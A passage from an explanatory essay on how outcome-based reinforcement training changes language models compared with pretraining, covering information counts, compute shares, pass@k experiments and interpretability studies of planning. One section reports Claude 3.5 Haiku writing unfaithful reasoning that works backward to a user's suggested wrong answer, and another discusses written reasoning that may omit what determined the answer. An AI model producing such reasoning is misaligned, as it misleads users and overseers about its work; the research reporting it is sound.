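Two days after Byrnes's essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an explanation of why outcome-based training works despite these numbers. Millidge had at first accepted reasoning like Ord's and was puzzled that the training worked so well. Outcome-based training often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps (updates of the parameters). Large gains can appear within ten steps, whereas a model learns practically nothing in ten steps of pretraining.

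Millidge answers that pretraining and verdicts provide information about different things. Pretraining scores a model on every token, and most tokens in a solution have little to do with whether it works. A mathematician may write "hence" or "so", and a model that predicts the right one lowers its loss without getting better at mathematics. For someone who only wants correct solutions, nearly all of this information is noise. A verdict gives at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the solution works.

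Millidge's main evidence is a comparison of imitation and outcome-based training on the same text. Developers can have a model attempt problems, keep the successful attempts, and train the model to imitate them token by token. If bits per token were what mattered, this should easily beat outcome-based training, but Millidge says it does worse. The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the model wrote the text itself, so the only new information is that the checker accepted it. A careful count of bits therefore wouldn't predict a large advantage for imitation. This kind of imitation also discards the failed attempts, which outcome-based training can learn from.

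Millidge compares the effect to the quick drop in loss late in pretraining when developers suddenly reduce the size of each update. Smaller updates average out more of the noise and let the model make finer adjustments. In pretraining, that improvement is spread over an enormous number of small prediction tasks, whereas in outcome-based training it all goes into the rewarded task, and other abilities stay about the same or get slightly worse. This fits Ord's guess about depth and breadth, although Ord was explaining a weakness and Millidge a strength.

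The number of bits needed may also be small. Suppose a base model has learned a thousand ways to approach a kind of problem, and only one works reliably. Identifying that one takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, the same amount that outcome-based training contributed in Byrnes's example. Byrnes said that Millidge's account complements his own.

Several of Byrnes's readers argued that the few bits from outcome-based training could be the ones that matter most. One said that pretraining supplies a vast number of facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, but that a model's goals and general ability to reason may take very little information to specify. The reader noted that a complete reinforcement learning program fits in 500 lines of code. Byrnes broadly agreed, but said that pretraining also shapes goals, since a model learns from human text what people who want something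 tend to do next.

Engineering practice somewhat supports the idea that the change is small. Developers often train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leave the original ones unchanged. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a library for post-training, says that reinforcement learning needs only small adapters because it extracts about one bit per attempt. If adapters of this size work as well as training the whole model, outcome-based training doesn't need to store much information. The improvement can still be large. Another commenter estimated that perhaps a millionth of the information in OpenAI's o3 came from outcome-based training, and observed that o3's advance over the earlier GPT-4o was clearly far more than a millionth.

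### How much compute developers spend on it

One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that a sensible company moves compute between the two kinds of training until an extra hour on either would bring the same benefit. If a fifth of the compute goes to outcome-based training, the reader argued, that training can't be weak.

This argument is right about the last hour of training, but it doesn't tell us which kind of training contributed more in total. Another commenter pointed out that pretraining has strongly diminishing returns: multiplying its compute by ten removes only about 11 percent of the loss that a model could still avoid. So an extra hour of pretraining may add little even if the earlier hours supplied most of the model's ability. Byrnes replied that outcome-based training makes a small change that companies value highly. When they can, companies get this change more cheaply by imitating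 a model that already has it, but nobody can build the best model that way.

Outcome-based training's share of compute is uncertain and seems to have grown. In the first reasoning models, it added something like 1 percent to the cost of pretraining. For one later model, DeepSeek spent more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost on post-training. Byrnes used an estimate of 20 percent of all training compute for leading models, but said it could be over half for all he knew. In the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (January 2026) attributed major gains in capability to this kind of training and said AI companies were concentrating on scaling it up.

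The highest figure comes from the coding company Cursor. According to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of that model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The 85 percent isn't all outcome-based, since "additional training" can include more prediction of text. Composer also specializes in coding and was built on another company's model.

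Each kind of training's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in calculations or chip time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the time generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company that used 20 percent of its calculations on reinforcement learning would spend a third of its chip time on it.

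Small experiments suggest that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning depends on the total budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained language models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. With little compute, starting reinforcement learning earlier didn't make up for a weaker base model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that, in a much simplified network, pretraining should get the largest share, while the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. We can't infer the right share for a leading model from either result, but both make it doubtful that one kind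 of training simply replaces the other as budgets grow.

Researchers also disagree about how much more compute would help. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised the score on a maths competition from about 33 to 66 percent, while letting the model use a hundred times more compute to answer raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. He estimated that matching the second gain through training would take 10,000 times more compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods have since probably improved the returns. It also says that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of compute at answering time, a benefit that Ord's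 comparison leaves out.

### Why the base model has to succeed sometimes

Outcome-based training can only reinforce attempts the model makes. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of 16 and a success rate of 0.1 percent per attempt, only 1.6 percent of groups contain a success. If the success rate is one in a million, about one group in 62,500 does.

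*The Invisible Leash* (2025) states formally that the training can't sample a solution to which the base model gives zero probability. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the limit is the number of attempts that developers can run. An untrained model that succeeds once in $10^{100}$ attempts would in practice never produce a success to learn from. AlphaZero could start from random play partly because self-play gave it an opponent of its own strength, so it won about as often as it lost however badly it played, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability.

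Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and outcome-based training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from text similar to the tasks developers will later reward. Millidge explains that ordinary internet text teaches English and general facts but contains few examples of someone carrying out a long task on a computer step by step. Mid-training supplies these examples, so the model succeeds often enough to learn from outcome-based training and has less left to learn at that stage.

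*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a small-scale example of such a stage. Its models first train on problems that take two to ten operations. In mid-training, 80 percent of the budget goes to problems of 11 to 14 operations, and the rest goes to the easier ones so that the model doesn't forget them. Reinforcement learning then uses the same mixture. Cursor did something similar with Composer 2, the predecessor of Composer 2.5. It trained Kimi K2.5 further on text with a lot of code, then rewarded it for finished tasks. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower loss in the first phase led to better performance after the second. Shen and colleagues found the same relation in chess.

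This dependence on a good base model supports Byrnes's view that imitation supplies most of what a model needs. However, the text a model imitates may come from another model that was trained on outcomes. Byrnes says that if one company trains a model on outcomes and another trains its own model to imitate the first model's published reasoning, the second model's skill should count as coming from outcome-based training. That seems fair, but it makes it much harder to tell how much each kind of training contributed, because we need to know how the text was produced as well as how the model learned from it.

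### What a count of bits can settle

Counting bits gives good evidence about where a model's knowledge came from. Ten million attempts, each judged right or wrong, give at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, about the length of a long novel. Pretraining on $10^{13}$ tokens at 3 bits each offers nearly four terabytes, three million times as much. A model could not have learned the facts of chemistry, the grammar of forty languages and the contents of the mathematical literature from those judgments alone.

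But 1.25 megabytes can hold many methods, and a method can determine whether a model solves a problem. In Byrnes's example, pretraining alone gives a success rate of 0.1 percent. Outcome-based training alone would give practically zero, because the model would never produce a success to learn from. Together they give 90 percent. The first stage multiplies the probability of success by $10^{97}$ and the second by 900. The model would almost always fail if either stage were missing, so the logarithms of these factors, though they can be added, don't measure separate shares of the ability.

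We also can't tell from the size of the second factor what training selected. With ten bits, training could select a method that the base model had copied from a textbook, or a combination of steps that no person had written down.

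## Experiments that compare models before and after outcome-based training

To find out what outcome-based training selects, researchers compare a trained model with the base model it started from. They give both models many attempts at each problem and check whether the base model ever succeeds. One attempt per problem isn't enough, because the trained model nearly always does better, and it would do so whether it had learned a new method or had only become more reliable at an old one.

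### Many attempts at the same problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every attempt fails. A model that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time has a pass@1000 of $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent.

Researchers average this over a set of problems, and which of two models has the higher average can change as $k$ grows. Suppose one model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems, while another always solves 12 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model scores higher, 12 percent to 10. With 100 attempts per problem, the first solves practically all of them and the second still solves 12.

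Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of maths problems. To reduce noise, they drew $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers contains a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct one, so pass@2 is 50 percent.

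The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every problem set. On one set, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

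Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves. After 450 steps, its pass@1 on the training problems had risen from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, while its pass@256 had fallen from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. On problems they had held back from training, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent and pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. The model had become much more reliable, but it could solve fewer of the problems within 256 attempts.

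Some of the base model's successes could be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time and have a pass@1000 of 63 percent. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 primary-school word problems they examined, and to five of six AIME problems, excluding a seventh that was unclear. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing. Lucky guesses alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

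A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training, called distillation, can bring in new reasoning patterns, while outcome-based training, as developers then practised it, could not. But R1 had gone through outcome-based training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether R1 got those patterns from that training or from its own, much larger base model.

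### Better answers without the training

If outcome-based training only makes a base model's likely answers more likely, a better way of drawing answers from the base model should work about as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method that raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to one. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

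Nobody can do this calculation for every possible answer, so the method revises a draft instead. The model writes a stretch of text, then the program picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. The program keeps one of the two versions, using a rule that favours the likelier one. It repeats this ten times for each stretch, which takes almost nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

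Developers more often sharpen each token's probability separately, which can give a different result. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 40 percent of the time and then always continues in the same way. It starts with B the other 60 percent of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations. If the first token's probabilities are raised to the fourth power and rescaled to sum to one, the model starts with B 84 percent of the time. If the same is done to the probabilities of complete answers, it starts with A 61 percent of the time, because the single A answer has a probability of 40 percent and each B answer has only 30 percent. Sharpening complete answers therefore makes the choice of the first token depend on what can follow it. This is search in the narrow sense, but it scores answers by their probability under the base model, without a checker.

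The percentages below are for a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics and tested on competition maths problems (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and difficult science questions (GPQA). The outcome-based training used only maths problems.

| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Sharpening each token | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
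| Outcome-based training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On the maths problems, even the ordinary token-by-token method achieved two-thirds of the gain from training. But some of the comparisons make the new method look better than it is. Training another model, Phi-3.5-mini, raised its maths score only from 40.0 to 40.6 percent and lowered its programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 percent, so the trained version was easy to beat.

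The method also seems to stop working on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a newer model, Qwen3-4B. On the 2024 AIME, the method scored 9.6 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for ordinary sampling and 23.1 percent for the trained model. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 13.8 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for always choosing the most likely token and 22.9 percent for the trained model. Long answers explain some of the low scores, because the method made the model fail to reach a final answer more often. Even so, these results are decent evidence that training does more than make the most likely answers more likely.

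To find which token choices produced the gain, Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write and replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' choices differed. About 4 percent of the text came from the trained model, and this recovered 90.5 percent of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the gain alone. But an answer was about 6,200 tokens long, so 4 percent is roughly 250 tokens, and each replacement also changed what the base model wrote next.

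With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent. The mixture of the two solved 67.5 percent. Chance doesn't readily explain the mixture's lead over the trained model, but its lead over the base model is less certain. The trained model's choices may therefore help on problems where the trained model itself has lost variety, a benefit that its own pass@k doesn't show.

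### Random changes to the parameters

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced the usual training procedure with random changes to a model's parameters. They created up to 5,000 copies of the model, each changed slightly, and scored them on a small set of training problems. They kept the 50 best and combined their answers to each new problem by vote. With equal training computation, this method mostly matched or beat standard outcome-based training on models of up to 8 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry.

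In Gan and Isola's tests, such guessing scored close to zero on an untrained network and also failed on a very small pretrained model. They conclude that pretraining brings a large model's parameters close to many specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others. If so, outcome-based training doesn't have to move the parameters far or in a very precise direction.

The comparison was not quite even, because the standard methods usually gave one answer while 50 random copies voted on theirs. The standard methods improved a lot when they also voted, and a single random copy did substantially worse than 50. Much of the random copies' improvement over the base model was also superficial. On primary-school word problems, the 50 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 86.7 percent. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the base model had solved but answered in the wrong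 format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong.

The procedure also searches for outcomes, since it keeps the copies that score best. The findings support the view that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, but they don't show that imitation is enough without selection by results. Gan and Isola leave open how far their method could take a model beyond its base abilities, because the gains levelled off as they tried more copies.

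### Problems that only the trained model solves

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA reported the opposite of Yue's result. They continued outcome-based training for much longer and included unusual reasoning tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded while the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made. They concluded that a model trained long enough on novel tasks can discover ways of solving problems that are entirely absent from the base model.

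However, their graphs stop at 256 attempts. A base model that solves a problem 0.1 percent of the time has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. We can therefore conclude from zero successes that the success rate is low, but not that it is zero.

Byrnes is sceptical of their conclusion for a related reason, which is that the tasks seem to need long answers with many steps. In his twenty-step example, raising the success rate on each step from 10 to 95 percent raises the overall success rate from practically zero to 36 percent without any new method. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) develops the same argument and calls the exponential fall in success as the number of steps grows a "Multiplicative Barrier". It concludes that training overcomes the barrier by improving steps the model could already take, which makes previously unreachable solutions possible.

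Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" means the whole solution or the steps. If a checker could judge each step, an experiment could test whether the base model can already write every step. At 10 percent per step, the base model would need ten tries on average to find each correct step, and about 200 tries to find all twenty. If the base model wrote one of the steps only once in $10^{10}$ tries, the search would almost always fail at that step, and a trained model that wrote it regularly would have learned something new. A pass@k score for whole answers can't distinguish these cases, because the base model scores zero in both.

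Later experiments found gains and losses in the same training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the gains did not show in the overall score. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's.

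*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives an explanation for the losses. The model learns little from a problem it almost never solves, while updates from other problems make it more likely to use its usual approach. The rare correct approach can disappear before training has rewarded it often enough.

The loss of range also depends on what developers choose to maximise. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard outcome-based training maximises the average success rate, $p$, so raising one problem's success rate from 1 to 2 percent counts for no more than raising another's from 50 to 51. If training maximises $\log p$ instead, going from 1 to 2 percent counts for as much as going from 50 to 100. They approximate this by dividing each update by the number of successful attempts rather than all attempts. The resulting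 models used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than models trained in the standard way. Yue's result is therefore partly due to one training formula, and doesn't establish a limit on learning from outcomes in general.

The base model doesn't always overtake the trained model when both are given many attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on primary-school word problems. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They still call this sharpening, because the base model could already solve most of the problems and training didn't improve its internal ability to detect reasoning mistakes. However, there was little change to detect, since the gain was only three percentage points.

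*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising. The report describes this as an early phase that widens the range of problems the model can solve, followed by a phase of sharpening. It attributes the widening to reasoning patterns that had been dormant since pretraining, but pass@1024 would also rise if the patterns were new.

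### Search in written reasoning

Language models work through hard maths problems in writing much as people do. They try an approach, check results before relying on them, backtrack to an earlier point when the approach fails, and try another. Together these steps are search in the narrow sense, and the text records what the model has tried.

To create DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied outcome-based training directly to a base model, skipping supervised fine-tuning. The model came to write long reasoning in which it reflected on its work and tried alternatives, which showed that developers don't have to teach this behavior with worked solutions after pretraining. The behavior may not have originated in this training, however, because reflecting and trying alternatives are common in human writing, and several studies that Yue and colleagues cite found both in base models.

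One of Yue's examples is a base model's answer to an AIME problem that asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. The model sets up an equation, makes an arithmetic mistake and gets a negative number of residents. It writes that this is impossible, so there must be an error, and starts again. Its second attempt ends in the false statement that 900 equals 1,924. It then writes that it will try a different approach and reaches 73, which is correct. In this last calculation it writes 1,924 for 2,024 and 805 for 905, and the two errors happen to cancel. The base model had problem-solving skills, such as noticing an error and starting again, but used them unreliably.

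Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether that unreliability was the main thing that training corrected. They studied nine pairs of base and trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used each trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences of its written reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they found a pattern of activity that makes the base model carry out that step when added to its own activity.

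Venhoff and colleagues combined the base model and the trained model into a hybrid. The base model wrote the text, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the trained model's activity to choose a kind of move and pushed the base model toward it. For the four models trained only on outcomes, the hybrid recovered about 76 percent of the gap between base and trained model, with pushes at only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. When the researchers chose the kind of move at random, recovery in the two pairs they tested fell from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. They conclude that outcome-based training mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has.

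For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the hybrid recovered only about 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues take this to mean that imitation taught these models ways of reasoning that the base model lacked, though they acknowledge that their method may capture such models less well. This agrees with Yue's result for distillation.

The 76 percent is an average, and the explanation works less well for larger models on harder problems. On one set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 65.7 percent, the hybrid 80.6 and the trained model 95.9, so the hybrid closed only about half of the gap between the base and trained models. The method may be too crude to capture the rest, or the training may have taught the model something besides timing.

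Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the timing of a pause matters, because a pause at the wrong point can interrupt reasoning that was going well. Their trained model often writes "Wait" before checking a result. In one successful answer, it adds 404 and 405, writes "Wait", and then checks whether it has counted anything twice. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, its accuracy on the AIME fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent.

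Decisions about when to check, go back or continue control a search. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, the model copied these moves from people and learned from results when to use them. This fits with evidence that outcome-based training depends on a good base model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that models lacking moves such as checking and backtracking improve less under the same training, and that further pretraining on text rich in such moves makes them improve more.

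### Whether readable reasoning is evidence of imitation

Byrnes argues that the readability of models' written reasoning is another sign that imitation dominates. Pretraining on human text makes a model write readable text, but outcome-based training usually scores only the final answer, so one would expect the reasoning to drift toward whatever works best, readable or not. Karpathy has suggested that developers can tell this training is working properly when models stop reasoning in English. Some drift does occur. For example, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning. But most models' reasoning is still closer to ordinary prose than to random tokens, and Byrnes infers that outcome-based training has changed the models much less than pretraining did.

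One of his readers objected that a model can compute in unfamiliar ways and still write readable text. Mathematicians and Go players often say they saw an insight before they could put it into words, and then write it down in familiar terms. A language model has to use text to carry its work from one step to the next, so it may also compute something new and express the result in old words. Its written reasoning can be readable but leave out steps, use words in altered senses, or fail to describe what determined the answer.

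Byrnes replied that he was denying only that outcome-based training had transformed models completely. He compared a teenager in a first number theory class with the same person many years later, working at the frontier of the subject. The teenager couldn't understand the notes they would write as a researcher, even the parts in words. If outcome-based training had changed a model that much, people would have similar trouble understanding its reasoning.

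The comparison supports a limit on how many new concepts the model can use in its written work, but it is weaker evidence about what the model computes between tokens. The text might also stay readable simply because human language is already a good medium for reasoning, and a model that starts out fluent in it gains little by leaving it. In that case, a model could learn many new methods from outcomes and still describe them in English.

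### Combining skills

Much of the recent work tests whether outcome-based training can teach a model to combine skills in ways it hasn't seen. *Primitives and Paths* argues that sharpening can't explain all the observed gains, and cites an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. For example, if $g$ doubles each letter and $f$ reverses a word, then $f(g(\text{cat}))$ is "ttaacc". Outcome-based training then helped the models learn combinations they hadn't seen, and the skill carried over to new settings. With 25 functions there are 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 ordered triples, so a model gains far more from learning to combine functions in general than from memorising examples.

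*Composition-RL* (2026) tried something similar by joining pairs of real maths problems. Models trained on these two-part problems also improved on three-part problems. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent on the three-part problems, compared with 40 percent after ordinary outcome-based training, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78 percent, compared with 58. It looks like the models learned to combine solutions, but greater reliability on each part could also explain the gains. If the three parts are independent, raising the success rate on each part from 74 to 89 percent is enough to raise the overall score from 40 to 69 percent.

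In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the structure of models' solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as $3\times7+5$. After outcome-based training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and used arrangements of operations that hadn't come up in training. They learned arrangements that split the work evenly before those with a long chain of dependent steps, some of which remained difficult. The new arrangements are better evidence than a higher score alone that the models combined operations in new ways, although the operations themselves were ordinary arithmetic.

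*OMEGA* (2025) found that outcome-based training produced strong gains on separate maths skills, but that these didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. Models didn't improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of strategy from those in training. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of *Composition-RL*, where training directly rewarded solving combined problems. *OMEGA* acknowledges that models can learn to combine skills if the skills are closely related and training strengthens them together.

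In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described it as an open question whether outcome-based training gives models new abilities. There is strong evidence of sharpening in the small open models of 2025 that most of these experiments used, and good evidence from controlled tasks that training can teach models to combine known steps in new ways. None of these experiments clearly shows a model learning an elementary step that its base model could not take. But people also solve most hard problems by combining known steps, so a model limited to new combinations could still reach results that nobody has written down.

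It is less clear how far these findings apply to the strongest current models. Companies have trained them on outcomes for longer and on many more kinds of task, often with repeated actions and feedback. Yue and colleagues suggested that such interaction could overcome the limits they found. Testing this would require comparing a leading model with its base model over thousands of attempts at problems with checkable steps. Outside researchers can't do this unless a company gives them access to the base model.

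## Evidence of planning inside the network

Researchers can't tell from a model's scores whether it chose a word because of something it was going to write later, so they examine the network while it runs. At every layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token it has read. In Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, each list has 5,376 numbers. The activations contain everything the network has worked out about the text so far, so if the model is planning a later word, they should contain some trace of it.

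### Reading activations and changing them

Probing means training a small program, the probe, to read something specific from the activations. To look for planned rhymes, a researcher can have a model complete a thousand rhyming couplets, record its activations at the end of each first line, and train the probe to predict the last word of each second line. The simplest kind of probe computes

$$\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

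where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the result into a probability for every possible word. If the probe does well on couplets it didn't train on, the activations contain information about a word that the model hasn't written yet.

A probe may find information about a later word that the model doesn't use. Suppose a first line ends with "grab it". The activations there record the sound of those words, and a probe trained on enough couplets can itself learn that poems often rhyme this sound with "rabbit". It would then predict the rhyme even if the model did nothing to choose one until the last word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a simpler example, a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many later numbers from its activations, even though counting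 in twos takes no planning.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether it writes something different. They may set a pattern of activity to zero, strengthen it, or copy in activations from a run on another text (patching). If a change at the end of the first line makes the second line end in "rain" instead of "trick", the activations there affect the rhyme. A probe can't show this, because it only reads activations. Interventions can also mislead, since a large enough change makes a model write nonsense. Careful researchers therefore check that random or irrelevant changes don't have the same effect.

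### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used interventions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, writes a couplet. Because a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce Haiku's internal activity with 30 million "features", only a small number of which are active at once. Many features have a meaning people can recognise, such as the word "rabbit" or a sound that rhymes with "it". The researchers could then trace which features activated which others.

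Researchers gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced how the model produced "rabbit", they found that features for the rhyme had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the sound and the subject combining to produce "rabbit" only once it reached the last word.

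When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, which changed the last word only when they did this at the line break. The planned word also influenced the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which made Haiku more likely to write "like". Suppressing "rabbit" replaced the comparison with a phrase that suited "habit".

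To see how general this was, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word 70 percent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Haiku wrote a sensible line leading to the added word, even though that word broke the rhyme.

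Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may improvise the rest, or the second network may lack features for some of the words. They also say their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published cases are ones where it worked. These limits leave open how often Haiku plans, but they don't weaken the evidence that it planned this couplet.

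The same study contains another case of working backward, this time in arithmetic. The researchers asked Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 without calculating it. The features behind that number came from the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's written reasoning led to those instead. On a problem it could solve, which needed the square root of 64, Haiku gave the correct value of 8 whatever they suggested.

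This is a good example of search in the broad sense, because when the goal changed, the intermediate step changed to fit it. Haiku found the step by division, much as one solves $3x+5=20$ without trying candidates. But it worked toward the user's number rather than the correct one. Students who have looked up the answer in the back of the book also work backward from it, so a model could have learned this by imitation.

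### Writing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen used the idea behind the poem experiment to define latent planning by two conditions. The model must internally represent a later word or concept, and that representation must cause the model both to write it (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). A probe can't establish either condition because both are causal.

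Their example of a failure is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would satisfy the first condition. But the second condition fails because the model would have written "is" anyway. Predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses English articles. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because the next word will be "accountant". They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks like this. The two smallest always wrote "a". The middle models did better with size, and the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. On a similar task about how many dogs were left, models below 14 billion parameters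 could get the number right and still write "there are 1 dog", so the smaller models' failures weren't simply due to an inability to work out what was coming.

Inside the models, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and they fed into features that favoured "an". When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five where a model had failed, that probability rose sharply, while strengthening random features didn't help. Where the right article was "a", the changes made almost no difference, presumably because "a" is the default and requires no plan.

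Hanna and Ameisen address two alternative explanations. First, the pattern for "accountant" might resemble the output for "an" and directly make "an" more likely. When they blocked every indirect route by freezing the other features, the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features. Second, a model could treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would leave nothing to plan. They reply that models also choose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", which is much harder to see as one word.

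Rhymes gave a different result. The models completed 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. It wrote most of the second line without much influence from the rhyme. Near the end of the line, features for "the line is about to end" became active, and these made the model retrieve the sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the largest models used the new rhyme in up to about 40 percent of cases, which is forward planning. If the model was planning for the new rhyme, the words leading up to it should have suited it better than the original words did, but the model was about equally likely to finish either version with the new rhyme.

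The larger models prepared for some words a short distance ahead by writing whole phrases such as "in the night". Both kinds of planning grew with model size in this family, and forward planning grew faster. But even the model with 14 billion parameters seldom planned more than a word or so ahead.

### Whether other models plan their rhymes

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a bolder conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called latent planning a universal mechanism. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged a model's activations over many first lines of each kind and added the difference at one token:

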